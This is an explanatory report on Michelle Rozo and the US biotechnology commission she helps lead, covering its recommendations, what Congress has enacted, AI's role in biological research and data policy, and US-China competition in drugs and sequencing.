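# Michelle Rozo on AI, biotechnology and national security competition

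## Who is Michelle Rozo, and what did her commission propose?

Michelle Rozo is a molecular biologist and former US defence and White House official. Since January 2023 she has been vice chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary, bipartisan body that advises Congress on how advances in biotechnology affect national security. Biotechnology is the use of living organisms, or parts of them, to make products or solve problems. An early example is human insulin from engineered bacteria, first produced in 1978. Rozo argues that artificial intelligence is speeding up the field, that China is overtaking the United States in parts of it, and that the US government has only a few years to respond. Much of her case rests on the commission's two reports, an interim one from December 2023 and a final one from April 2025.

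### Career

Rozo holds a bachelor's degree from Northwestern University and a doctorate from Johns Hopkins, both in biology, according to her official NSCEB biography, *Dr. Michelle Rozo*. She studied severe infectious diseases as a staff scientist with the Naval Medical Research Center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, a centre of US biodefence research.

*Michelle Rozo*, a biography that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission posted for a hearing in February 2024, lists a science fellowship in the office of Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat. It also lists a State Department post as senior adviser on Cooperative Threat Reduction, the US effort to help other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials. At the Defense Department, Rozo was principal director for biotechnology in the research and engineering office. From 2021 to 2022 she was director of technology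 and national security at the National Security Council, where she advised the president and the national security adviser on biotechnology.

She then became vice president of technical capabilities at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in companies whose technology could serve US national security agencies. Whether she still holds that job is unclear. The commission's biography, online in August 2026, and the 21st Century China Center's *Michelle Rozo*, an undated university profile, both describe it in the present tense. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Michelle Rozo*, a speaker biography from 2024, opens with In-Q-Tel, while the Chamber's 2026 version opens with the commission and goes straight on to her earlier government posts. In her most recent account, *Prepared testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo*, Rozo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee only that "I now work with the intelligence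 community on emerging technologies", which would fit In-Q-Tel or other employers.

### The commission

Congress created the commission through section 1091 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. Its task was to review advances in emerging biotechnology and consider the "methods, means, and investments necessary" for the United States to develop the technology and meet its defence needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). The commission is an advisory body in the legislative branch. It can draft a bill and lobby for it, but it cannot direct an agency or fund a programme.

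The biotechnology commission was modeled on an earlier commission on artificial intelligence, as McKenzie (2024) noted in *New Biotech Commission Issues Interim Report*. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who helped lead the earlier commission, is also a member of the new one. The biotechnology commission began with twelve members. Four were sitting legislators, one from each party in each chamber: Senators Todd Young and Alex Padilla and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. The other eight came from industry, universities and government.

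ExecutiveGov (2023) reported the selection of Jason Kelly as chair and Rozo as vice chair. Kelly is co-founder and chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells for other businesses. He stepped down as chair on 12 September 2024, and the commission chose Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, to replace him. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024) gives Kelly's stated reason as a return to full-time focus on Ginkgo. The head of a biotechnology company therefore led the commission for about eighteen months. The commission later recommended billions of dollars in public money for the sector, although it did so under Young. Kelly's seat appears to be unfilled, as NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* lists only the other eleven original members.

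The commission's legal authority runs out on 31 December 2026.

### Terms

Some terms recur throughout Rozo's testimony and the commission's publications. AIxBio is the commission's shorthand for the combination of AI and biotechnology. Biological data means measured information about living systems, such as DNA sequences, protein structures and experimental results. These data are AI-ready when they are labelled, standardised and documented well enough to train AI models. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or other biological parts. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that scientists have used to predict hundreds of millions of protein structures.

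Gene synthesis means making physical DNA from a sequence written on a computer. Gene synthesis screening means checking orders and customers for signs of danger before a supplier makes or ships the DNA. Biosecurity is protection against deliberate misuse of biology, and biosafety is protection against accidents.

### The interim report of December 2023

Kelly and Rozo opened NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023) with a letter that called the United States "still the global biotechnology leader". They warned that China was investing billions of dollars to overtake it, and that the United States should not forget what had happened with semiconductors and 5G. They and their colleagues stressed mostly domestic obstacles: federal oversight of biotechnology products was unclear, and the country lacked both the facilities to make them at scale and the workers to run those facilities.

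The commissioners' plans had three aims: to prepare the government for what they called the age of biology, to speed up innovation, and to protect against misuse while promoting norms of responsible use. They devoted ten pages to innovation and three to misuse.

The commissioners used the interim report largely to explain their research plan, and promised "comprehensive policy recommendations to be issued in 2024." They also attached some draft legislation, and the first proposals concerned farming. One would create a senior adviser for national security inside the Department of Agriculture, because the commissioners considered food supply a security matter and thought the department had weak links to security agencies. Another would set up an interagency committee, under two White House offices, to coordinate oversight of biotechnology.

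The four legislators on the commission turned the farming proposals into bills in May 2024, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces Introduction of Agricultural Bills*. The Agriculture and National Security Act included the adviser's post. Two years later, the act was still not law. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists it among the amendments submitted to the fiscal year 2027 defence bill, with Khanna as its sponsor. Congress acted faster on the proposals for the Defense Department, enacting a group of them in December 2024, seven months after the commission put them forward, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024).

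### The final report of April 2025

On 8 April 2025, NSCEB published its full recommendations in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025). In the opening letter, Young and Rozo wrote that a little over a year earlier they had judged the United States to be in the lead, but "we now believe the United States is falling behind in key areas". The commissioners based their conclusions on more than 1,800 consultations, site visits, meetings with foreign governments and a review of public and classified material, though outsiders cannot check the classified part.

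The commission finished the text of its report in 2024, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns*, before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in university research funding and cut staff at the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration. The report's assessment of American weakness therefore leaves out some of the largest changes to American biomedical research in the months before publication.

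The commission made 49 recommendations and grouped them under six headings, which it called pillars.

| Pillar | Examples of what the commission wanted |
|---|---|
| Prioritise biotechnology at the national level | A coordination office in the White House; a senior official for biotechnology in each relevant agency |
| Help the private sector bring products to scale | Simpler regulation; a public investment fund for start-ups; shared plants for testing production before commercial launch |
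| Maximise the benefits for defence | Ethical principles for military use; wider use of biotechnology across the armed forces |
| Out-innovate strategic competitors | Better access to biological data; research centres in the national laboratories; safer and more secure research |
| Build the workforce | Training for federal staff and for workers at all skill levels; recruitment of trusted foreign talent |
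| Work with allies and partners | Biotechnology diplomacy; joint protection against misuse |

The fourth pillar contains the proposal most closely related to AI, the Web of Biological Data (WOBD), which would give US researchers a single point of entry to federal biological datasets. The second pillar includes limits on certain Chinese suppliers, an idea Congress was already considering in the BIOSECURE Act.

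The commission's main recommendation was that the government commit at least $15 billion over five years, or about $3 billion a year. It warned that any smaller sum would risk holding back innovation and product development. The commissioners wanted public money to attract private capital rather than pay for the whole industry. The government would do this by sharing the cost of early research and factories and by giving investors more confidence that someone would buy the products.

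The commissioners wrote that the United States had to act within three years, by the spring of 2028, or risk a setback "from which we may never recover". They based this deadline on a prediction that biotechnology would have a "ChatGPT moment", when AI makes the field suddenly and visibly more capable and widely used. If China got there first, they wrote, the United States would never catch up. This claim is much stronger than saying that China is gaining ground, because it is true only if the first country to get there can keep its lead. The commissioners therefore proposed a two-track strategy to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". They still supported working with China "where prudent" on biosafety and biosecurity standards.

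### What Congress has enacted

Rozo told the Senate subcommittee on 4 August 2026 that Congress had taken legislative action on 40 of the 49 recommendations and that 26 provisions had become law. Provisions and recommendations are different units, so these figures don't show that more than half of the recommendations had been enacted.

A provision is a passage in a statute, and a recommendation is something the commission asked for. One recommendation can need several provisions. The commission's request for shared production plants, for example, led to one bill for the Department of Energy and another for the Department of Commerce. A single bill can also serve several recommendations, as the bill to create the coordination office does with four. A provision may carry out only part of a recommendation. NSCEB (2026) was more careful about this than Rozo had been, reporting in its September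 2026 newsletter that, as of 1 August, 26 enacted provisions reflected 25 recommendations "either in full or in part". That left 24 of the 49 recommendations with nothing in law. The newsletter did not say how many of the 25 Congress had carried out in full.

"Legislative action" is an even looser measure, because the commission includes action taken by just one chamber of Congress. In its August newsletter, the commission also counted nine recommendations that had become part of White House executive actions (NSCEB, 2026).

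Most of the enacted provisions date from before 2026. Young and Rozo put the total at 21 on 1 January in NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), so Congress added five in the next seven months. This is still a good record for an advisory commission, though having four members in Congress to sponsor the bills no doubt helped.

The National Biotechnology Coordination Office, the commission's first recommendation (1.1a), is the most important item still missing. The commissioners thought the federal approach to biotechnology was piecemeal, with no one senior enough to run a national strategy. They wanted an office within the Executive Office of the President whose director would coordinate the agencies on competition and regulation. The congressional commissioners introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act to create the office the day after the final report came out.

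That bill had not become law by the summer of 2026. In June, Bice submitted it as an amendment to the next defence bill, in a text posted by the House Rules Committee (2026). House appropriators asked the White House science office to report on what resources a National Biotechnology Initiative would need, according to NSCEB's *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process*, which suggests that the initiative did not yet exist. The headlines in NSCEB's *Latest Work*, which run to 4 November 2026, include no announcement of the proposed office.

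Congress did include an office with a similar name, the Biotechnology Management Office, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, as INSS's *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes. This Pentagon office can organise the military's own work on biotechnology, but it has no authority over the civilian agencies that regulate crops and medicines or fund most biological research. Those agencies were a large part of the reason for wanting a White House office.

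### Rozo's words and the commission's

The views associated with Rozo appear in three kinds of document, which are not equally good evidence of what she thinks. Her testimony and interviews are the most direct. An early example is Rozo (2025), *Testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo*, which she prepared for a House subcommittee on the day the commission released its final report. Even in these sources, her views are hard to separate fully from the commission's, since she often appears on its behalf and repeats its lines.

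Members of both parties and outside experts from quite different careers had to be willing to put their names to the interim and final reports. Rozo shares responsibility for the contents, but a given sentence may reflect someone else's priorities. For instance, the final report contains a warning that drone warfare "will seem quaint" beside genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers. She endorsed the report, but did not necessarily make that prediction herself. The opening letters are closer to her own voice, because only she and the chair signed them.

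The commission's staff have written white papers on AIxBio and, since the final report, longer discussion papers on science policy, regulation and competition with China. These papers need not reflect the commissioners' positions. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *NSCEB Publishes Paper on Accelerating American Innovation*, described the first discussion paper as a set of observations from expert consultations that "may support future policy recommendations". However, Rozo cited the staff paper on US-China competition in her August 2026 testimony to support her claim that China is now surpassing the United States in some areas of drug innovation.

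## What does Rozo expect AI to do for biotechnology, and why does she stress data?

Rozo expects AI to speed up the whole path from studying a gene to selling a product. She told the House subcommittee in April 2025 that biology's complexity had long limited what people could do with it, and that AI and better engineering tools were now changing this. She and the commission stress data because AI models need measurements of living things to learn from.

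### From data to new molecules

The NSCEB staff paper *Driving AIxBio Innovation Through Data and Standardization* (2024) explains that a model learns patterns from examples, and that more examples usually make it more accurate. Kelly described one common training method in *Biotech 101* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2024), an interview with him and Rozo for the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. A gene is a string of chemical letters. Developers hide some of the letters, have the model guess them, and adjust the model when it guesses wrong. After training on enough genes, the model can tell which sequences look like ones that work in nature.

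The best-developed example is predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Scientists used to need months or years in the laboratory to work out a single shape. AlphaFold, an AI system trained on a public archive of measured shapes called the Protein Data Bank, can now predict a new protein's shape from the sequence of molecules in its chain.

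Researchers can also use AI to propose molecules that nobody has made. In Breaking Defense's *Congressional biotech commission calls for $15B over 5 years to catch up* (2025), Rozo said that generative AI suggests new structures faster than any person could, and simulations then show which might work. Scientists would make only the promising ones instead of running many test batches.

She expects AI to help after the design stage too. In ChinaTalk's *Biotech 201*, the second part of the interview, she said models could use health records and past trial results to plan better clinical trials, for instance by choosing the right patients. Other models would run the robots that manufacture the drug.

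Robots can also run experiments, and developers can use the results to train a better model. Rozo (2024) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in *Prepared statement by Michelle Rozo* that AI tools were already running autonomous experiments. One company she named, BioMap, says it improves its large biological model with results from 100,000 square feet of high-throughput laboratories. The commission's staff were more guarded about automation. They said robots are more consistent than people, whose results can vary with the angle at which they hold a pipette, but an automated laboratory is expensive and hard to switch to a new kind of measurement.

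In 2024 Rozo told ChinaTalk that AI was working "somewhat well" for designing small molecules, the category that includes most pills. She said protein design was at an early stage, and designing viruses or more complex organisms was still some way off.

### Hundreds of millions of researcher-years

Rozo told the House subcommittee that AI models were predicting protein structures and designing drugs, work that would once have taken "hundreds of millions of researcher-years". She did not show her working, but the number probably comes from AlphaFold. Its public database holds about 200 million predicted structures, and a common rule of thumb is that one structure used to take one researcher about as long as a doctorate. The sum depends on how long that is:

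- 200 million structures × 1 year each = 200 million researcher-years
- 200 million structures × 5 years each = 1 billion researcher-years

By this method her figure is, if anything, cautious. But the method assumes that scientists would otherwise have measured all 200 million proteins, which they would never have done. In about fifty years they have added a little over 200,000 measured structures to the Protein Data Bank, roughly one for every thousand predictions. Many proteins are also so similar that scientists could already estimate one shape from another. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how easy it has become to predict a structure, but not to how much work AI has replaced. It also covers only protein structures, so it doesn't support the part of her claim about designing drugs.

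### How would anyone know that the "ChatGPT moment" had come?

ChinaTalk asked both guests this question. Kelly said he didn't know, and Rozo offered two signs. Her answer is in the second part of the interview, which is undated. The first part is dated 25 March 2024, and its free version ends at the question that opens the second, so her answer almost certainly dates from then too.

Her first sign was a jump in the share of drugs that get through clinical trials. She put the current rate at "maybe 6% to 8%" and said she would look for 70% or 80%. At that rate, a company would need to test fewer than two candidates for each success, on average, instead of 12 to 17.

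This is a very demanding test, because a drug normally has to pass three phases of trials, and the overall success rate is the product of the three phases' rates. If those rates were equal, each would be about 41% today (0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.07), and each would have to rise to about 90% to meet Rozo's threshold (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73). If AI raised the first phase's success rate to 100% but didn't change the other two, the overall rate would still be only 17%.

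Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, thought that even 50% sounded "crazy", because reaching it would seem to require a predictive model of an entire human body. Kelly replied that a model only has to recognise patterns. For example, some cancer drugs fail because they provoke a dangerous immune response, and a model trained on enough such responses could avoid them without simulating the immune system. This is a good answer if the data exist, but Kelly proposed collecting them from human cells in the laboratory, and drugs that work in cells often fail in people.

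Rozo's other sign was useful designs unlike anything in nature. Evolution has tried only a small share of the possible proteins, so a model that produced working ones from outside that set would be doing more than copying. She thought both signs would become clear only once such products reached the market, well after the breakthrough.

She also warned that a breakthrough in biotechnology comparable to ChatGPT might go unnoticed. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, so anyone could judge it. Private companies build most biological AI tools with their own data, and a company or country could achieve such a breakthrough without the rest of the world knowing.

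A year later she described the moment differently. In her House testimony she defined it as "both a technological leap and its wide-spread public embrace", which rules out a breakthrough hidden inside a company. She was also inconsistent about the timing. She told the subcommittee that "we are arriving at" the moment, but Breaking Defense quoted her that day as saying that America was "struggling to get to" it, and the commissioners, in their final report published the same day, treated it as still to come. These statements are consistent if "arriving" meant "about to arrive", and she went on to say that the breakthroughs were about to happen. But policymakers could not tell from this how much time they had. In her August 2026 Senate testimony, Rozo mentioned neither AI nor biological data, although that hearing was about health care.

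### What AI-designed drugs have shown so far

Drug trials have not yet come close to Rozo's first sign. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. The company called this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. If so, no such drug has completed all three phases, so nobody can yet calculate an overall success rate. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would be 2029 or 2030, after the commission's deadline of spring 2028. Even then rentosertib would be a single success, and showing a rate of 70% would take results from dozens of drugs.

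Rozo had used Insilico as an example in February 2024, when she repeated the company's claim that AI had cut a discovery process of several years to 18 months, at a fraction of the usual cost. That claim is about the work before trials, not how many drugs pass them. It does reveal a gap in her test, because faster discovery could produce many more drugs without raising the success rate. If AI let companies bring 200 candidates to trial instead of 100, and 7% still succeeded, patients would get 14 new drugs instead of seven.

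The evidence for novel designs is better, at least in the laboratory. The commission's staff cited work by Ruffolo and colleagues, who used AI to design gene editors, the proteins that cut DNA at a chosen place. The editors worked in human cells even though their sequences were very different from any known in nature. This is only a start by Rozo's standard, since she wanted to see such designs in mainstream products.

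### Why the data matter

An AI system can learn chess by playing against itself, because its developers know the rules and can generate as many games as they like. But the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that the underlying rules of biology are mostly unknown. Developers therefore have to rely on large sets of measurements.

Rozo thinks scientists have far too few biological measurements. She told Schneider and Ottinger that they have sequenced "one drop of the entire ocean of genomic data" and have barely studied the organisms that survive in deserts, the Arctic or the deep sea. In the second part of the interview, she said that whoever has the largest or most diverse "code base", meaning the stock of known genetic sequences, "has a chance to win out". In April 2025 she told Congress that the United States did not treat biological data "as the precious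 strategic resource it is". The commissioners added that China gathers data from abroad while closing off its own.

Like the commission, the National Academies' experts called high-quality biological data a strategic national asset. It is less clear that having the most data gives a country a lasting lead. AlphaFold's developers stood out for how they used a public archive that was open to all their competitors. The UK Biobank also suggests that organisation can matter more than size. It links the genetic, medical and imaging records of 500,000 people under one set of access rules, and researchers have used it to publish more than 18,000 papers. The United States holds far more raw data but gets less out of them, according to Judd (2026) in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a policy paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium.

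### The four proposals

The commissioners seem to have seen this too. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, section 4.1 of NSCEB's final report, contains four proposals, two to make existing data easier to use and two to produce more. All four now have bills in both chambers of Congress.

| Proposal | Lead agency | Bill | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Biological Data | Department of Energy | Web of Biological Data Act (S. 4770 and a House version) | June 2026 |
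| Standards for AI-ready data | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069, H.R. 7907) | Early 2026 |
| Sequencing life on public lands | Department of the Interior | America's Living Library Act (S. 4023, H.R. 7832) | Early 2026 |
| Network of cloud labs | National Science Foundation | Cloud LAB Act (S. 2676, H.R. 7801) | August 2025 (Senate), March 2026 (House) |

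**The Web of Biological Data.** A researcher who studies the diversity of microbes may now have to search ten or more databases, each with its own format and approval process, according to Judd. The WOBD would replace those searches with one and add tools for analysis. A national laboratory would manage it, and any dataset on it would have to follow common standards. The bill would give the laboratory one year to run a pilot and five to complete the system, according to NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026). The Senate version went to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee on 11 June 2026. Two months later, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), part of the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, still listed no action on the House bill after its introduction.

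**Standards for AI-ready data.** The commissioners wanted NIST, the federal agency for measurement standards, to define "AI-ready" and apply the definition to large government-funded datasets. Researchers would have to make the data available to other people's software within a year of collecting them, describe them in a form that computers can read, and include the raw measurements and the controls. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*, which went to the Commerce Committee in March 2026, would give NIST two years to settle these details. It would also have NIST set up a public database as "a single point of access" for AI-ready data from federal agencies. This database sounds very much like the WOBD, so two agencies could end up building similar databases if Congress passed both bills as written.

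**Sequencing life on public lands.** The Interior Department would start with five national parks, chosen by competition, then add twenty more and finally extend the work to other federal land. Staff and local graduates would collect samples of plants, animals, fungi and microbes for sequencing. There is a good precedent in Yellowstone, where a hot-spring bacterium yielded the enzyme that made it practical to copy DNA in the laboratory. Bice offered the bill as an amendment to the fiscal year 2027 defence bill, but NSCEB lists it only as submitted. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

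A cloud lab is an automated laboratory that scientists can use remotely. Few universities can afford to build one, so under proposed legislation the National Science Foundation would link existing cloud labs into a network and pay for at least five new ones. congress.wiki's *Cloud LAB Act of 2025* (2025) describes the Senate bill as a 12-year pilot programme in which labs would compete for grants. That bill went to the Commerce Committee in August 2025. The House version had not advanced beyond introduction by June 2026, according to AIP's *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology (Cloud LAB) Act of 2026* (2026).

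### Doubts about the data plan

Privacy is the most difficult objection. Judd warns that combining several records, each harmless alone, may reveal whom they describe. The usual reply is to leave most data open and control access to the sensitive part. Judd's example to follow is All of Us, a federal health study with more than 750,000 participants, in which approved researchers analyse the data inside a secure system and can't download them. But the National Academies found a serious drawback for AI in this arrangement, because researchers could train a model inside the system but could not take it out. The programme feared losing control of the data. The commissioners would settle most access rules case by case, which leaves the conflict between privacy and AI training unresolved for human data. The conflict hardly arises for plants and microbes, which is a good reason to start with them.

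Another doubt is whether more data would help if its quality is poor. Holko, Wilbanks and Howell (2026), in *AI-Ready Biodata Is America’s Next Strategic Infrastructure*, point out that many biological datasets are noisy or badly labelled, and that many genetic datasets come mostly from people of European ancestry. They support the general approach of the commission, which Holko once advised, but warn that automated labs without common standards would just produce "more inconsistent data faster". On this view, Congress should pass the standards bill before funding cloud labs.

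Money is also a problem. Holko and colleagues think tens of billions of dollars over a decade would be reasonable, which could exceed the $15 billion over five years that the commission wanted for its entire programme. They note that the government requested about $27 billion for biodefence-related work in fiscal year 2026 alone. Congress has considered much smaller amounts. In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee added three items of $5 million each for AI-ready biological data, according to NSCEB's *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025). Preparing data properly also takes researchers time. The standards bill would require NIST to avoid overburdening them and to ensure they receive enough federal money to comply.

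Some critics would leave the job to companies, which know what data they need and might find early federal standards a hindrance. Holko and colleagues accept this for narrow fields, but argue that companies won't pay for data that take decades to collect or that mostly benefit others. Kelly told ChinaTalk that no venture capitalist would have funded ImageNet, the public collection of labelled pictures that helped start the boom in image recognition, because its benefits went to everyone.

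The government may also be doing some of this already. In its July 2025 *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House called for minimum quality standards for biological and other scientific data used in AI, investment in automated cloud labs, and a look at sequencing life on federal lands. These match three of the commission's four proposals. The plan did not include a single entry point for biological data, but in November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and federal agencies are already preparing biological data for it. Judd replies that the mission makes common rules more urgent, as do Holko and colleagues, because without them agencies will bring incompatible formats and access rules into the new system. This is a persuasive case for standards but a weaker one for a separate WOBD, which Judd presents as a design that the Genesis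 Mission could use.

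## Why does Rozo think the United States could lose to China in biotechnology?

Rozo thinks the United States could lose because the Chinese government has backed biotechnology as a national priority for twenty years, while American agencies and investors have each focused on their own part of it. She has become more confident of this since 2024, mainly because of what has happened in the pharmaceutical industry.

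### Three assessments

In February 2024 Rozo (2024) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that it was difficult to say how the United States compared with China in AI or biotechnology, though there were signs of "a close race". She thought China's system was better suited to combining the two. She also said the United States knew rather little about Chinese biotechnology. It had some understanding of Chinese drug companies, which had become leaders in CAR-T therapies, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. It knew less about Chinese work in farming and industry, and it was not tracking biotechnology the way it tracked AI or hypersonic weapons.

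In April 2025 Rozo told the House subcommittee that China was "catching up and in some key areas, already overtaking us". She said China was having a "DeepSeek moment", after the Chinese company whose AI model had come close to the best American ones that January at a much lower reported cost. In her view, Chinese companies had shown they could out-innovate American ones by producing not just copies but first-in-class drugs, which are the first to work in a particular way. She thought farming could be next, then industry and even defence. The DeepSeek comparison suits her point that China makes drugs more cheaply and quickly, but it fits her claim about innovation less well, because DeepSeek impressed people mostly by nearly matching American models for less money.

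In August 2026 Rozo told the Senate subcommittee that China was "no longer merely catching up" and that in key domains "they are surpassing us". This changed her position less than the wording suggests, because she had already said that China was overtaking the United States in some areas. She now named the main one, the invention of new drugs. In the two later testimonies she did not reassess the race in AI and biology that she had called close, or say whether Americans had learned more about Chinese farming and industrial biotechnology.

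### How China does it

Her 2024 testimony is her fullest account of China's methods. China had made biotechnology a priority in three five-year plans in a row, and by one estimate its central, provincial and local governments had put more than $100 billion into the life sciences.

Rozo thinks it matters which stage of research gets the money. The US government pays for basic research and mostly leaves companies and venture capitalists to turn it into products. China spends much less on basic and applied research ($77 billion in 2018, compared with $200 billion in the United States) and puts about 80% of its research budget into developing products. These figures cover all of science, not just biology, but they explain her complaint that an openly published American discovery can become a Chinese product with the help of Chinese public money.

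The Chinese state also invests through guidance funds, which mix public and private capital. In NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), the commission's staff counted more than 1,500 of these funds by 2020. Their combined fundraising target was $1.55 trillion, though they may not have raised that much. The commission has since conceded that many of the funds fail because their partners avoid risk or misuse the money.

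Talent programmes offer scientists Western-level salaries and laboratories if they bring their expertise to China. Rozo cited a 2019 Senate staff report that found some participants had misused US grants or passed on unpublished research. Chinese companies have also bought American firms for their technology or data, and Chinese operatives have stolen trade secrets, in some cases by digging up experimental seeds from American fields. She put the cost of Chinese theft of intellectual property across the whole economy at $600 billion a year, but gave no figure for biotechnology.

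Rozo objected that Chinese state-owned companies could buy land and sell to farmers in the United States, while China kept foreign investors out of its own biotechnology sector. China has begun to open up, promising in its 2026 five-year plan to allow foreign investment in more sectors. AstraZeneca pledged in January 2026 to invest $15 billion in China. The commission points out that China often wants intellectual property in return.

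### The case of BGI

Rozo's most detailed example is BGI, a Chinese company that sequences DNA. BGI started as a state-backed laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and separated from the academy in 1999 to join the Human Genome Project. In 2010 the China Development Bank gave it a ten-year, $1.5 billion loan. BGI bought 128 high-end sequencers from Illumina, the American market leader, and ended up with more sequencing capacity than anyone else in the world.

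BGI still depended on a foreign supplier, so in 2013 it bought Complete Genomics, an American company with its own sequencing technology. Illumina had made a rival bid, but US antitrust officials were worried about its growing dominance. The US committee that screens foreign takeovers for security risks cleared the purchase, which allowed BGI to build machines to compete with Illumina's. The Chinese government also chose BGI to build and run the China National GeneBank, which holds tens of millions of samples from people, plants, animals and microbes.

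BGI's business gives it access to a lot of other people's data. Illumina mostly sells machines, so its customers can keep their results private. BGI also sequences samples for its customers, some of them in China, and can see the results. State subsidies help it charge low prices, and in 2020 it said it could sequence a human genome for $100. American researchers and healthcare providers have used its services. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese institutions sold or donated BGI equipment to eighty countries.

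BGI has said that "none of BGI Group is state-owned or state controlled" and that all its work is for civilian and scientific purposes. Rozo replied that BGI had published at least twelve studies with the Chinese military since 2010. A privately owned company can still depend on state loans and contracts, so her evidence of close ties does not prove that BGI's denial is false. She showed that BGI could give foreign customers' data to the Chinese government, but not that it had. The Trump administration blocked imports from BGI and its affiliates in October 2026, but over alleged links to forced labour, according to ABC News' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026).

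The case is good evidence that long-term state funding, together with American technology and permission, can create a global company. It is weaker evidence that such a company will beat its competitors, since Illumina, by Rozo's own account, still had 80% of the world market in 2024.

### What holds the United States back

Rozo told ChinaTalk that federal agencies run good programmes, but within their own "swim lanes". The Energy Department funds biology for energy and the Health Department funds it for health, although the same research could serve both. She partly blamed training. People who understand AI, biology and semiconductors are rare, and companies can pay them far more than the government does. She thought the Chinese government was better at looking across fields and took more risks, though she said its system had limits too.

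Her other complaint is that investors favour medicine. She told the House subcommittee in 2025 that they were largely ignoring biotechnology for farming, industry, energy and defence. Venture capitalists like medicines because a successful one earns so much. Products for farming and industry take about as long to develop, earn less and have fewer successes to reassure investors. A company that wants to make plastics from microbes also has to compete with a huge petrochemical industry.

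This diagnosis doesn't explain why China is pulling ahead in medicine, as Rozo says it is. Medicine is the part of American biotechnology that investors fund best, so neglect of farming and industry can't be the reason. NSCEB staff argued that a loss in medicine would hurt other fields, because drug profits pay for science, talent and start-ups that those fields rely on. This prediction about the effects of falling behind is plausible, but it doesn't explain the cause.

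The staff had a better explanation for medicine itself, which was that China made it easier to test drugs. Since 2018 a company there has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within a set period. Chinese hospitals also run many small early studies that doctors start themselves. In 2015 the government changed its definition of an innovative drug from new to China to new to the world. China approved 20 innovative drugs in 2019 and 66 in 2023. Thomas Bollyky, a health specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress that early trials in China are three to five times faster than American ones and cost a third to a half as much (Bollyky (2026), in *Maintaining America’s Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*).

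The United States could deal with some of this by changing its own rules. Bollyky suggested a quicker route for lower-risk early trials, modelled on Australia's. He also wanted more people to review applications. The two main drug centres at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still had 18% and 16% fewer staff than at the start of fiscal year 2025.

Some of the damage to the US position may be self-inflicted. Dov Zakheim, who serves on the commission with Rozo, wrote in The Hill's *America can’t afford to fall behind China in the race* that the United States still led in basic and applied biotechnology research, but that proposed cuts to federal research could undermine its efforts to stay ahead. That same week, Rozo told the House subcommittee that China was overtaking the United States in some areas, and complained that federal research funding had stagnated. In August 2026 she praised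 a tax break for company research but did not mention cuts to public research or to the FDA.

### What the licensing deals are worth

In 2026, Rozo cited the growth in licensing deals, in which one company buys the rights to another's drug. She told the senators that companies had signed more than 150 such deals with Chinese biotechnology firms in 2025, worth over $135 billion, nearly triple the previous year's total.

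Her figures match the published ones. Caixin's *Chinese Drugmakers Strike Record $136 Billion in Cross-Border Licensing Deals* (2026) gives 157 deals worth $135.7 billion, up from 94 deals worth $51.9 billion in 2024. The total value is 2.6 times the 2024 figure, so "nearly triple" slightly overstates the increase.

But most of the $135 billion has not been paid. The buyer of a licence pays some money upfront and promises more if the drug reaches certain milestones, such as approval. The $135 billion is the total if every drug reaches all of its milestones. Juan Valencia of PharmCube, the company that collected the figures, reports in *China’s Out-Licensing Deals Bear Fruit in 2025* that the upfront payments came to $7.0 billion, or about 5% of that total. Four partnerships also reached milestones in 2025, which brought in another $571 million.

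One of the four shows how slowly the rest of the money can arrive. In 2023 a Chinese company licensed a cancer drug, izalontamab brengitecan, for up to $8.4 billion:

- Upfront payment: $800 million
- Milestone payment in November 2025: $250 million
- Total from the two payments: $1.05 billion, or one-eighth of the headline

If most drugs continue to fail in trials, buyers will never owe most of the $135 billion.

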